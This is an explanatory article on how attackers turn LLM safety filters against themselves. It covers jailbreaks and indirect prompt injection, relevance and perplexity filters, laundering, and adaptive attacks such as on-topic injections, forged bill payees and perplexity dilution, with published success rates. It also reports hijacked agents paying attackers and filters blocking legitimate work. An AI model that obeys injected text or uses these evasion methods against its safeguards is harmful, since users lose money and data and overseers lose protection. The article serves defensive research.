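# Attacks that turn a defense's own filtering criteria against it

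## How a filter decides, and four ways to exploit the decision

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers who offer one to the public often add filters. A filter (vendors also say "guardrail" or "detector") inspects text on its way into or out of the model and passes, blocks or rewrites it according to a decision rule, or criterion. The criterion might be relevance to the user's task, fluency, or a classifier score below some limit. Any such criterion also describes what harmful content must look like to get through, so attackers can write content to fit it.

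Filters of this kind guard against two main threats. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model produces something its developer forbids. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the model, and instead leaves instructions in a document, web page or email that an AI system reads while working for an innocent user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

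Injection does the most damage when the model is an agent, a language model with tools that let it send messages, edit files or pay bills. An agent repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing agents' defenses, places the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. Anybody may have written that data, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an attacker did.

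Instructions and outside data reach the model through one channel. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases have a reliable fix, which is to submit queries in a way that keeps data from ever running as a command. David C doubts that language models will get one, since a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers have fallen back on partial measures, which Ma and colleagues sort into prompt-level defenses, system-level defenses and filters. Prompt-level defenses mark or rearrange the prompt to help the model tell data from instructions. System-level defenses limit what the agent may do and don't have to recognize malicious text, as filters must.

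### A score and a threshold

Many filters are classifiers. A small model gives the text a score, usually an estimate of the probability that it is an attack, and the system blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it blocks by mistake. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks tends to block more legitimate inputs too.

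In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released detectors as a careful operator might. Biswas fixed each threshold at the score that 99% of harmless prompts from a public dataset stayed under, for a false positive rate of 1%. The detectors then missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and on how much the attacks differed from the kind in the original dataset.

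Legitimate traffic vastly outnumbers attacks, so even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes this point about filters that screen every tool result an agent reads, and therefore reports how many injections each detector catches at that rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results at looser settings. One detector it tested ranked a random hijacked run above a random other run about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, that detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

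Filters also wrongly block some kinds of harmless prompts more often than others. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tested them alongside four existing ones. The best of their own was nearly perfect on ordinary test data (an F1 score above 0.98, where 1 is perfect), yet it blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on all three of their detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or better while blocking 10% or fewer of those prompts. The lowest average rate they could reach was about 23%. They chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. Even in normal work, though, Ma and colleagues found that two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

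### Four ways to exploit the rule

An attacker who understands a filter's rule can satisfy it, use the filter's processing to carry out part of the attack, use the filter's verdicts as feedback, or trigger the filter on purpose.

An attacker satisfies the rule by shaping harmful content until it scores as harmless. Twenty years ago, spammers did this to email filters by misspelling words that counted against a message and adding words common in legitimate mail, as Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017). Research on the practice dates from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool a simple classifier and leave the spam readable. Against a modern detector, the same task becomes an optimization problem. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) has the attacker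 minimize a quantity with two parts. The first shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give the forbidden answer. The second penalizes whatever the detector looks for, because without this penalty the search tends to find text so strange that detectors catch it easily.

An attacker can use a filter's processing as part of the attack only if the filter does more than block inputs. It might delete pieces of text, rewrite sentences, or choose which of several documents to keep. An input that would fail as an attack in its original form can then become harmful when the filter processes it.

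Each verdict gives an attacker information about the filter's rule. Someone who can submit text and see whether it got through can revise the text and try again. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lowd and Meek had already seen that spammers would have to guess which words counted in a message's favor or query the filter to find out. Sometimes the feedback is only a pass or fail, and sometimes it is a numerical score. In the tests of *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker could also read some defenses' explanations of their decisions.

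An attacker who trips the filter wants it to block legitimate content. NIST calls an attack that denies other users timely access to a system an availability breakdown, and separates it from an integrity violation, in which the system produces what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an early example from spam filtering, in which attack messages raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary once a filter had trained on them. An attacker can trip some filters without corrupting their training. Shire and Kim included a crude set of keyword rules for comparison, which caught 3.5% of attacks in ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. Anyone who can get security vocabulary into another person's text could set off a filter like that.

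### Evasion and laundering

In evasion, an attack passes because the filter fails to recognize it, and the attack would have worked at least as well with no filter. In laundering, passing through the filter helps the attack. The filter may remove evidence that would have exposed the attack, make the attack more trusted, or remove harmless content that would have diluted it.

An attack counts as laundering if it succeeds more often with the filter than without it, or if a later component trusts what the filter has passed. An experimenter can test the first condition by running the same attack with the filter on and off and comparing the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testing the second requires knowledge of the whole system, such as whether a document that has passed goes to the model with no further check, or whether the agent may act on it without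 asking the user.

A toy example from web security shows an attack that works only because of the filter. Suppose an electronic lock opens when it receives the word "open" by itself. Before each message reaches the lock, a sanitizer, which is a filter that cleans text instead of rejecting it, goes through the message once and deletes "open" wherever it appears. An attacker sends "opopenen", which the lock would ignore if there were no sanitizer. The sanitizer deletes the "open" in the middle, the remaining "op" and "en" join to form "open", and the lock opens.

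Programmers have made this mistake in real sanitizers when removing the tags that mark a script in a web page or the characters that point to a parent folder. GitHub's *Incomplete multi-character sanitization*, documentation for a tool that scans code for such errors, suggests repeating the deletion until nothing changes, or deleting individual characters instead of whole words. MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has described the flaw since 2006 under the name "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value". It recommends, more broadly, accepting only input that fits a strict specification and not relying on a list of bad things to look for. Any filter that edits text is exposed to some version of this flaw, but a filter that can only pass or block is immune because any text it passes on is exactly what it examined.

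The other half of the test, trust, involves no change to the text. Biswas describes an application that reads a low attack score as strong evidence of safety, so that a missed attack goes through "with the detector's endorsement". In every condition where Biswas could measure it, the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or lower. Part of this may be due to the threshold, since a missed attack by definition scores below it, and a very low threshold would force very low scores. Either way, the low score misleads an application that trusts it. Biswas also ran the indirect injections against two small language models with no other protection, and the detectors had missed most of the injections that worked.

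### What a pass is worth

How much to trust an input that passes a filter depends on the filter's error rates and the share of inputs that are malicious. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are malicious, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate passes 5 of them, along with 9,405 of the 9,900 legitimate inputs. Malicious inputs therefore make up 5 of the 9,410 that pass, or about 0.05%, and the designer of a later component could plan for roughly one bad input in 1,900.

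Now suppose that the attackers adapt and cut the detection rate to 10%. The filter passes 90 malicious inputs and the same 9,405 legitimate ones, so about 0.95% of the inputs that pass are malicious, or one in 105. The later components have not changed, and this is about 18 times the share they were designed for.

In general, if $p$ is the malicious share of all inputs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the malicious share of what passes is

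$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

While attacks are rare, the denominator barely changes, so the result is roughly proportional to the miss rate, $1-d$. In the example, the miss rate rises from 5% to 90%, which accounts for the factor of 18. If $d$ falls to $f$, the expression reduces to $p$, and a pass carries no information. If $d$ falls below $f$, inputs that pass are slightly more likely to be malicious than unfiltered ones. With a detection rate of zero, malicious inputs are 1.05% of what passes, because the filter still rejects 5% of the harmless ones.

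An operator might not notice that attackers have adapted, because the number of inputs the filter blocks falls only from 590 to 505 in every 10,000. In both cases 495 of those are false alarms, so the number of attacks blocked falls from 95 to 10. Averages over all inputs can also hide the problem. Biswas measured how far detectors' scores strayed from the true rates of attack, on a scale where 0 is perfect. One detector's error was 0.06 on attacks and harmless inputs together, but 0.91 on attacks alone.

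The example assumes that every attacker adapts and that the malicious share of traffic stays constant. If only some attackers adapt, the figure is between 0.05% and 0.95%. If news of a working bypass attracts more attackers, the figure will be higher.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

The 95% in that example depends on the attacks used to measure it. Developers often measure detection with static attacks, which are fixed and not tailored to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense in place. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much this difference matters.

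Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, from four families: carefully worded prompts, training the model on example attacks, separate filtering models, and checks that depend on a secret. Against each defense they used whichever of their four attack methods looked most promising. All four follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and revises them. Gradient methods calculate which small changes to the input would help the attack most. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In the search method, a language model suggests mutations to the most promising texts so far, roughly as in evolution. The fourth method used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The attackers had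 ample computing power and, in the strongest setting, full knowledge of the system under attack. Computer security has long worked from the same assumption, on the view that a defense should not depend on attackers lacking knowledge or resources.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, and 71% of the time even against the most resistant filtering model. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero. On a subset of cases that both the automated search and human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

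Fixed tests can make a defense look better than it is, for at least two reasons. The public collections of attacks are small, and developers build and tune their defenses using those same attacks, so a filter can do well by picking up surface features of a few familiar strings. A good result may also come from the underlying model rather than the defense. When Ma and colleagues ran a standard static attack on an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defense installed, so any defense added to that agent would have looked excellent.

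Researchers had already seen this pattern with image classifiers. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Many defenses followed that were reported to be highly robust against fixed attacks, but they failed against attacks tailored to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

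The 90% figure needs careful interpretation. Nasr and colleagues mostly used the same test as each defense's designers, and they warn that the rates are not comparable across defenses. They also examined whether a defense could be beaten at all, without considering the resources required. Ma and colleagues object that people often helped produce the attacks, which makes the exercise hard to repeat or scale up. Their own automated attacker learns only how often an injection succeeded and gets six rounds of revision. It raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and from 0% to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are well below 90%, but they show that an attacker with very limited feedback can sometimes get past a filter that had stopped every static attack.

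Adaptive tests remain patchy, however. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* still described those for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. The paper's own attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries and refines its pages separately for each defense.

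## Relevance filters and text written to fit the task

Most injections are unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user asks who designed a building, and one of the retrieved pages contains an order to write a shoe advertisement. Relevance filters use this mismatch by splitting the retrieved material into pieces, scoring each piece against the request, and passing on the pieces with the highest scores. Some defenses apply the same test to actions, comparing each step that an agent proposes with the user's task. Because these defenses test only for relevance, the developer needs no examples of attacks. An attacker gains little by merely rewording a command, but much more by writing about the subject of the user's request.

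### How a relevance filter ranks text

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model with the user's question. The filter, also called MINE, splits the retrieved text at sentence boundaries and merges short sentences until each span has at least 50 characters. An embedding model then turns the question and every span into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

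The simplest filter would keep the spans with the highest cosine similarity to the question. MINE looks instead for the set of spans that maximizes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s^2)-\alpha V$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the question and the average direction of the set, $V$ is the average squared distance of the spans from that direction, and $\alpha$, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, controls how much scatter counts against a set. The first term estimates mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, under a simplifying statistical assumption that makes it depend on $s$ alone. The second term penalizes outliers, on the theory that legitimate passages about one question resemble each other and an injected one differs from them.

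Trying every possible set of spans would take far too long, so the program gives each span a weight and adjusts all the weights together over 20 steps. It then keeps the five heaviest spans from a short text, or the 40 heaviest from a long one. It puts the heaviest span first because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

The scatter penalty makes static attacks much less likely to succeed. On short texts, Phan and colleagues found that plain ranking by cosine similarity let 7.6% of attacks succeed on Llama-3.1-70B and 10.6% on Qwen3-30B. With MINE, about 0.5% succeeded on both, compared with more than 70% with no defense. The filter barely lowered accuracy on clean texts, where Llama answered 92.2% of questions correctly with it and 92.5% without it.

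Now suppose the attacker writes on topic. Four passages of equal length score 0.82, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.12 for relevance to the question, and a plain ranking filter keeps the top two. The attacker wrote the one that scored 0.79. The filter raises the attacker's share of what the model reads from a quarter to half, because it removes two harmless passages, along with anything in them that contradicted the attacker. If the larger share makes the attack succeed more often, this is laundering by crowding out.

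A scatter penalty offers limited protection in this case because two passages that both closely resemble the question must also resemble each other to some extent. If they score 0.82 and 0.79, their cosine similarity to each other is at least about 0.30, and an attacker who imitates the surrounding page can push it much higher. At a similarity of 0.4, $V$ is 0.33 and the pair loses 0.13 points, but at 0.9, $V$ is 0.05 and the pair loses only 0.02.

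Phan and colleagues tested MINE against an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings. The attacker wrapped the instruction in material on the document's subject, so the filter had to keep or discard the two together. One such span was planted near each end of the document. With Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% of the time on long ones, which averaged about 4,000 words. Static attacks on the same long texts had succeeded 0.4% of the time. The model also answered fewer questions correctly, down from 89% under static attacks to 65%.

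Even so, the filter blocked most of these attacks. With no defense, they succeeded 90.2% of the time on short texts and 98.9% on long ones, so the filter reduced the attacker's success much more than crowding out increased it. Phan and colleagues do not isolate why the filter did so much worse on long texts. One likely factor is that it keeps 40 spans from a long text, so an attacker's span only has to rank in the top 40.

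They slightly overstate the case in calling MINE the only usable defense under this attack. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, held the attack to 16.3% on short texts while the model still answered 80% of questions correctly. The comparison is also weak evidence of how the other defenses would fare against attackers who had studied them, since this attack was designed around MINE. The 23.2% figure comes from one attack design, and an attacker who kept revising might do better.

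### Harmful actions that suit the task

A filter that checks actions can more easily catch an injection when the requested action is unrelated to the user's task. In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning of an agent that had resisted injections and found that it had often refused because the requested tool had no connection with the user's goal. They designed an attack to remove that clue. Their program uses records of ordinary runs to estimate which tool the agent would probably use next, then picks the harmful tool whose description is most similar. For example, an agent ordering coffee might plausibly transfer money but has no reason to delete a file. The program also improves the wording of the injection by analyzing why earlier versions failed.

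To choose the tool, the attacker has to know which one the agent has just used. A member of the public who plants text on a web page wouldn't know this, but the operator of an outside service that the agent consults might.

With no added detector, the attack succeeded 26.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 20.3% on DeepSeek-R1 and 35.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On three small open models, the rates ranged from 44.4% to 69.3%. Wang and colleagues then tested two existing detectors separately. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent still proposes the same action. It cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 by about half, to 13.3%. Pi-Detector, a classifier that screens what tools return, reduced the rate to 16.1%. MELON was more effective against AutoHijacker, the strongest of the earlier attacks in the comparison, cutting its success rate on GPT-4.1 by three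 quarters, from 12.0% to 3.0%.

However, most of the new attack's success came from its wording. When Wang and colleagues switched off the tool selection, the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 26.1% to 21.4%. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 60.6% to 52.7%.

If no harmful action fits the task, the attacker can invent a connection. Nasr and colleagues tried this against sandwiching and against Spotlighting, which adds special markers to the prompt. Both are prompt-level defenses meant to keep the model's attention on what the user wants, and both leave the model to judge what is relevant. On a standard benchmark for agents, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks raised the rate above 95% for both defenses. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

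Nasr and colleagues show one successful attack on sandwiching, in which the injected text presents the attacker's steps as a prerequisite for completing the user's request. They describe this as a common technique but don't count how many of the successful attacks used it. Restating the user's request is a poor defense against such an attack. If the model accepts the false prerequisite, it has to carry out the attacker's steps to complete the request, so the reminder may only give it more reason to do so.

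### When the user leaves the choice to the content

Ma and colleagues gave the automated attacker in AutoDojo far less information than the search that broke sandwiching had. The attacker can put text in at least one place that agents will read, such as a hotel review or a bill. Its only feedback is a count of successes, such as payments received, and it cannot count failures. It cannot see the model, the model's reasoning or the user's request, and it doesn't know which defense is running, though it knows from published research what kinds exist. The same injection also has to work on every agent that reads the text, whatever its user asked for.

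In each round, a strong language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some did better than others, and writes a new one. More rounds helped the attack a little. When PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, defended an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after the usual six and 30.8% after twelve.

In one run, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that the attacker has tampered with. In the static version of the attack, the bill contains an urgent message addressed to the AI assistant. PIGuard, which in these tests scored each sentence and deleted the ones it flagged, removes nearly all of the message. In the adaptive version, the file contains an ordinary-looking bill that lists the attacker's account as the payee and says the payment details have changed. No sentence reads as a command to the assistant,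 so PIGuard passes the whole bill and the agent pays it.

Unlike PIGuard, which never sees the user's request, DataFilter reads the request and the tool results together. It is a language model trained to strip injected instructions out of those results. Adaptive attacks still raised the success rate against DataFilter from 12.6% to 33.4%.

The outcome depended heavily on how much the user had left open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three classes. A fully specified request names the action and all its details, as when the user asks to change an address and types out the new one. A parameter-open request names the action but leaves some detail to outside content, as when the user asks to pay the bill in a certain file. An action-open request leaves the action to the content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. The table gives the percentage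 of attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Static attack, all tasks | Adaptive attack, all tasks | Adaptive, fully specified | Adaptive, parameter-open | Adaptive, action-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 32.3 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 17.3 | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 18.5 | 45.8 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 38.2 | 54.2 |

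Action-open tasks are the most dangerous even with no filter, so the agent accounts for part of the pattern. But the filters also helped less on those tasks. Compared with no filter, ProtectAI cut the adaptive attack's success by 88% on fully specified tasks and by only 42% on action-open ones. PIGuard cut it by 46% and 32%, respectively.

These figures depend on a narrow set of tasks. The benchmark has only four action-open tasks, which are paired with different attack goals to make 24 test cases. PIGuard's 54.2% therefore represents 13 successful attacks. Banking tasks account for 81 of the 109 successful attacks behind its overall 28.0%. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack's success rate also varied widely by model, from 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash to 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

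Ma and colleagues repeated the tests on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 12 action-open tasks. Two of its three groups of tasks showed the same pattern. The exception was the group of everyday errands, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defense succeeded more than 66% of the time in every class. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents make much the same tool calls on these errands however the user words the request, so they encounter the injections equally often.

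An attacker usually has to give up some effectiveness to get past a filter. Ma and colleagues tested an attacker that also learned why each attempt had failed and what scores PIGuard had given it. Its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the model writing the injections had optimized for passing the filter and produced text that passed but was worse at steering the agent. This tradeoff mostly disappears on an action-open task, because the agent looks for things to do in ordinary data and the filter lets ordinary data through.

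A better measure of relevance would not solve this, because a relevance check can reject only actions that the request does not allow. A fully specified request allows one action, so the check can reject everything else. But "Pay the bill in this file" allows a payment to whatever account the file names, and "Do everything on my to-do list" allows whatever is on the list. An item that an attacker adds to the list is relevant to the request, and a forged account number is the detail that the agent opened the file to find. A filter strict enough to block them would also block genuine items and account numbers.

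Telling them apart requires facts that the request and the text don't reliably supply, such as who wrote the item or whether the user has paid this account before. Some system-level defenses use such information by tracking where each value in a proposed action came from, and they held up much better than the filters in AutoDojo. Phan and colleagues accept a similar limit for question answering. They distinguish injections from planted passages that give a false answer to the user's question, and note that such passages are on topic by construction.

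### Reasoning about the task and reading the context

Two defenses from 2026 try to make better use of the user's request. The first shifts the judgment from the text to the agent's action. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most defenses check whether text looks like an injection, but the attacker controls how it looks. The attacker cannot change the user's task, so the researchers train the agent's model to write out two checks before each tool call. The model must point out any attempt in the latest tool result to divert it from the task, and justify the planned call from the user's task alone.

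The training has two stages. First, an attacking model generates injections against an undefended agent and earns rewards for succeeding and for using strategies unlike those already collected. He and colleagues added the novelty reward because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, and a defender trained on the results learns to resist little besides that trick. In the second stage, the defending model practices on the collected attacks and earns rewards for refusing the injected task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning soundly.

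They tested the method, called RETA, on two small models with six kinds of adaptive attack. With RETA, the attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, and none reached 10%. With no defense, the averages were 32.1% and 14.2%. PIGuard gave no measurable protection in the same tests, where attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 33.8% of the time.

Training on varied attacks and adding the reasoning and combined rewards both seem to help. The most effective of the six attacks, an evolutionary search, succeeded 50% of the time against a version of RETA trained only on static attacks. Training on the varied attacks, without the reasoning and combined rewards, reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method reduced it to 7.5%. However, each attack had only 40 test cases, so 7.5% means three successes. He and colleagues chose cases in which the undefended agent was already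 vulnerable, which makes the test harder than a random sample would.

In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly wrote that the injected task was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. In the others, it rejected outside data that the user's task required, so it failed to do what the user wanted. This second kind of failure is another instance of the delegation problem. A rule that every action must follow from the user's task alone would, if taken literally, stop an agent from working through a to-do list or reading a payee's details off a bill. He and colleagues don't break down their results by how much the user delegated, so it is hard to tell how far the low attack rates would carry over to action-open tasks.

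The second defense is still a filter, but it judges each sentence in the context of the user's request and the whole document. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes how it scores each sentence using two vectors. The first represents the sentence by itself. The second represents the difference the sentence makes to its context. To compute it, an embedding model processes the request and the document, then does so again with the sentence removed, and the program subtracts one result from the other. A small neural network, trained on labeled examples, turns the two vectors into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and the filter deletes any sentence that scores above 0.5.

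Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AutoDojo, used its attacker to test the filter on GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was zero with static attacks and 8.0% with adaptive ones. On AgentDyn, where the tools and tasks were unlike those in the training examples, the rates were 3.5% and 8.6%. In the same adaptive tests on AgentDojo, 26.7% of attacks succeeded with PIGuard and 33.8% with DataFilter. The improvement was largest on the banking tasks, where PIGuard had done worst. There, 5.6% of attacks succeeded with the new filter and 56.2% with PIGuard. A filter trained to notice more than relevance can evidently still detect attack text that fits the task, at least when the attacker has only six rounds to disguise it.

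The context mainly helped this filter keep legitimate sentences, and did not help it catch more of the adaptive attacks. When Liu and colleagues removed the surrounding sentences from its input, the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDyn fell to 4.9%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 36.7% to 16.7%, because the filter deleted so much harmless text.

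Further training on paraphrased attacks made the filter stricter, but the agent completed fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, giving the paraphrases 5% of the weight in training cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 8.0% to zero, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn, the same weight cut the attack success rate to 1.6%, but the agent completed only 3.3% of its tasks. Liu and colleagues advise operators to tune the weight separately for each kind of work. They also note that the filter judges whole sentences, so if an attacker works an instruction into a sentence that the task needs, the filter must either pass the instruction or delete the needed information along with it.

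## Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

A perplexity filter screens text for fluency, blocking text that a language model would have been very unlikely to predict. Unlike a relevance filter, it can do this without the user's request. The first machine-optimized jailbreaks ended in strings of unrelated word fragments, so perplexity filters separated them almost perfectly from ordinary prose. Attackers have since found several ways to write fluent attacks.

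### Measuring surprise

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it received, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has a surprise of 9. Perplexity averages the surprise over the text and then undoes the logarithm:

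$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

A whole-text filter computes one perplexity for the entire input. Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, for a perplexity of about 20. An attacker adds ten odd tokens at 9 nats each. The average rises to 4.2 nats and the perplexity to about 67, so a filter with a threshold of 50 blocks the prompt. The attacker then adds a hundred more ordinary tokens. The average falls to 3.4 nats and the perplexity to about 30, and the prompt passes with all ten odd tokens still in it.

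A windowed filter computes the perplexity of short stretches of text and compares the highest one with the threshold. A ten-token window over the odd part gives about 8,100, however much ordinary text surrounds it. The simplest version cuts the text into fixed blocks, which can split the odd part in two. Two blocks with five odd and five ordinary tokens each would score only about 400. A sliding window moves one token at a time, so at some point it covers all ten odd tokens.

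Attackers dilute surprising text with predictable text to lower its average perplexity. In *GhostPrompt* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged almost every prompt that carried an optimized string, until the attacker repeated the ordinary part of the prompt four times. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a variant for planted documents, in which the attacker repeats the malicious passage itself. A model can easily predict the second copy from the first, so the average falls until the document looks more fluent than genuine ones. A filter that scores short windows of text separately should resist both attacks, because the optimized string and the first copy of the passage remain as surprising as before.

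### The filter against early attacks

The best-known early method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string, keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The objective doesn't reward readable text, so the search usually produces gibberish.

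Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-text and windowed perplexity filters on 20-token GCG strings aimed at five small chat models. They set each threshold at the highest score among a set of harmful requests with no string added, so the filters had to detect the string rather than the harmful intent. The windowed filter, which used fixed blocks of ten tokens, caught every attack. The whole-text filter caught every attack except 1% of those on one model.

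They then gave the optimizer a second goal, low perplexity, and varied its weight. At a weight of 10%, the strings almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight the attack worked about as well as the bare request, and any greater weight made it useless. Ten-token strings did somewhat better than 20-token strings, succeeding 52% of the time instead of 32% and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time instead of 17%.

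In image recognition, an attacker can usually satisfy two such goals at once by changing thousands of pixels slightly. Tokens can't be changed slightly, only replaced. Jain and colleagues therefore treated their result as specific to the optimizers available in 2023, and left open whether stronger ones would overcome the filter.

### Attacks that read as ordinary text

One improvement was to choose tokens for fluency from the start. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks against eight defenses: a trained classifier, a language model asked for a yes or no, a perplexity filter, three changes to the prompt, a paraphrasing step, and further training of the agent's model. They took 100 test cases from a public benchmark, half of them harmful actions such as payments and half data thefts,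 and ran them on agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defense.

Zhan and colleagues used AutoDAN against the perplexity filter. It writes the added string from left to right, picking each token both for its effect on the agent and for how naturally it continues the text. The filter flagged 1% of these attacks on each agent. The fluent strings also made the attack on the Llama agent far more effective than the plain injections, which had no added string and faced no defense. Those had succeeded only 9% of the time on the Llama agent and 56% on the Vicuna agent.

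This filter was lenient. Zhan and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity among tool results that contained the plain injections, and scored each result as a whole. They did not measure how any of the defenses affected legitimate use.

In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter filter and an attack that adds no string. The attack goes through a forbidden request word by word, trying up to 20 substitutes for each. It keeps a substitute if it moves the model's internal representation of the request closer to the average for harmless requests and a second model judges that the meaning is unchanged. The filter measures perplexity in a ten-token window that slides along the prompt, with a threshold that only 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts exceeded. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on two of the 13 models.

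| Attack | Added length (Vicuna-13B) | Vicuna-13B, no filter | Vicuna-13B, filter | Qwen-7B, no filter | Qwen-7B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | none | 34.0 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| GCG | 106% | 89.9 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (templates) | 4,679% | 89.3 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 521% | 66.0 | 18.9 | 56.6 | 18.9 |
| TAP | 647% | 70.0 | 14.5 | 69.8 | 20.1 |
| LatentBreak | 6% | 74.8 | 66.7 | 87.4 | 83.7 |

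The AutoDAN in the table is not the method of the same name that Zhan and colleagues used. It evolves long handwritten templates, which are fluent on average but contain odd phrases that a sliding window picks up. PAIR and TAP use one language model to write natural-language jailbreaks against another, yet the filter removed at least two thirds of their successes. Length probably explains part of this, because a longer prompt has more windows and an odd phrase in any of them is enough to block it.

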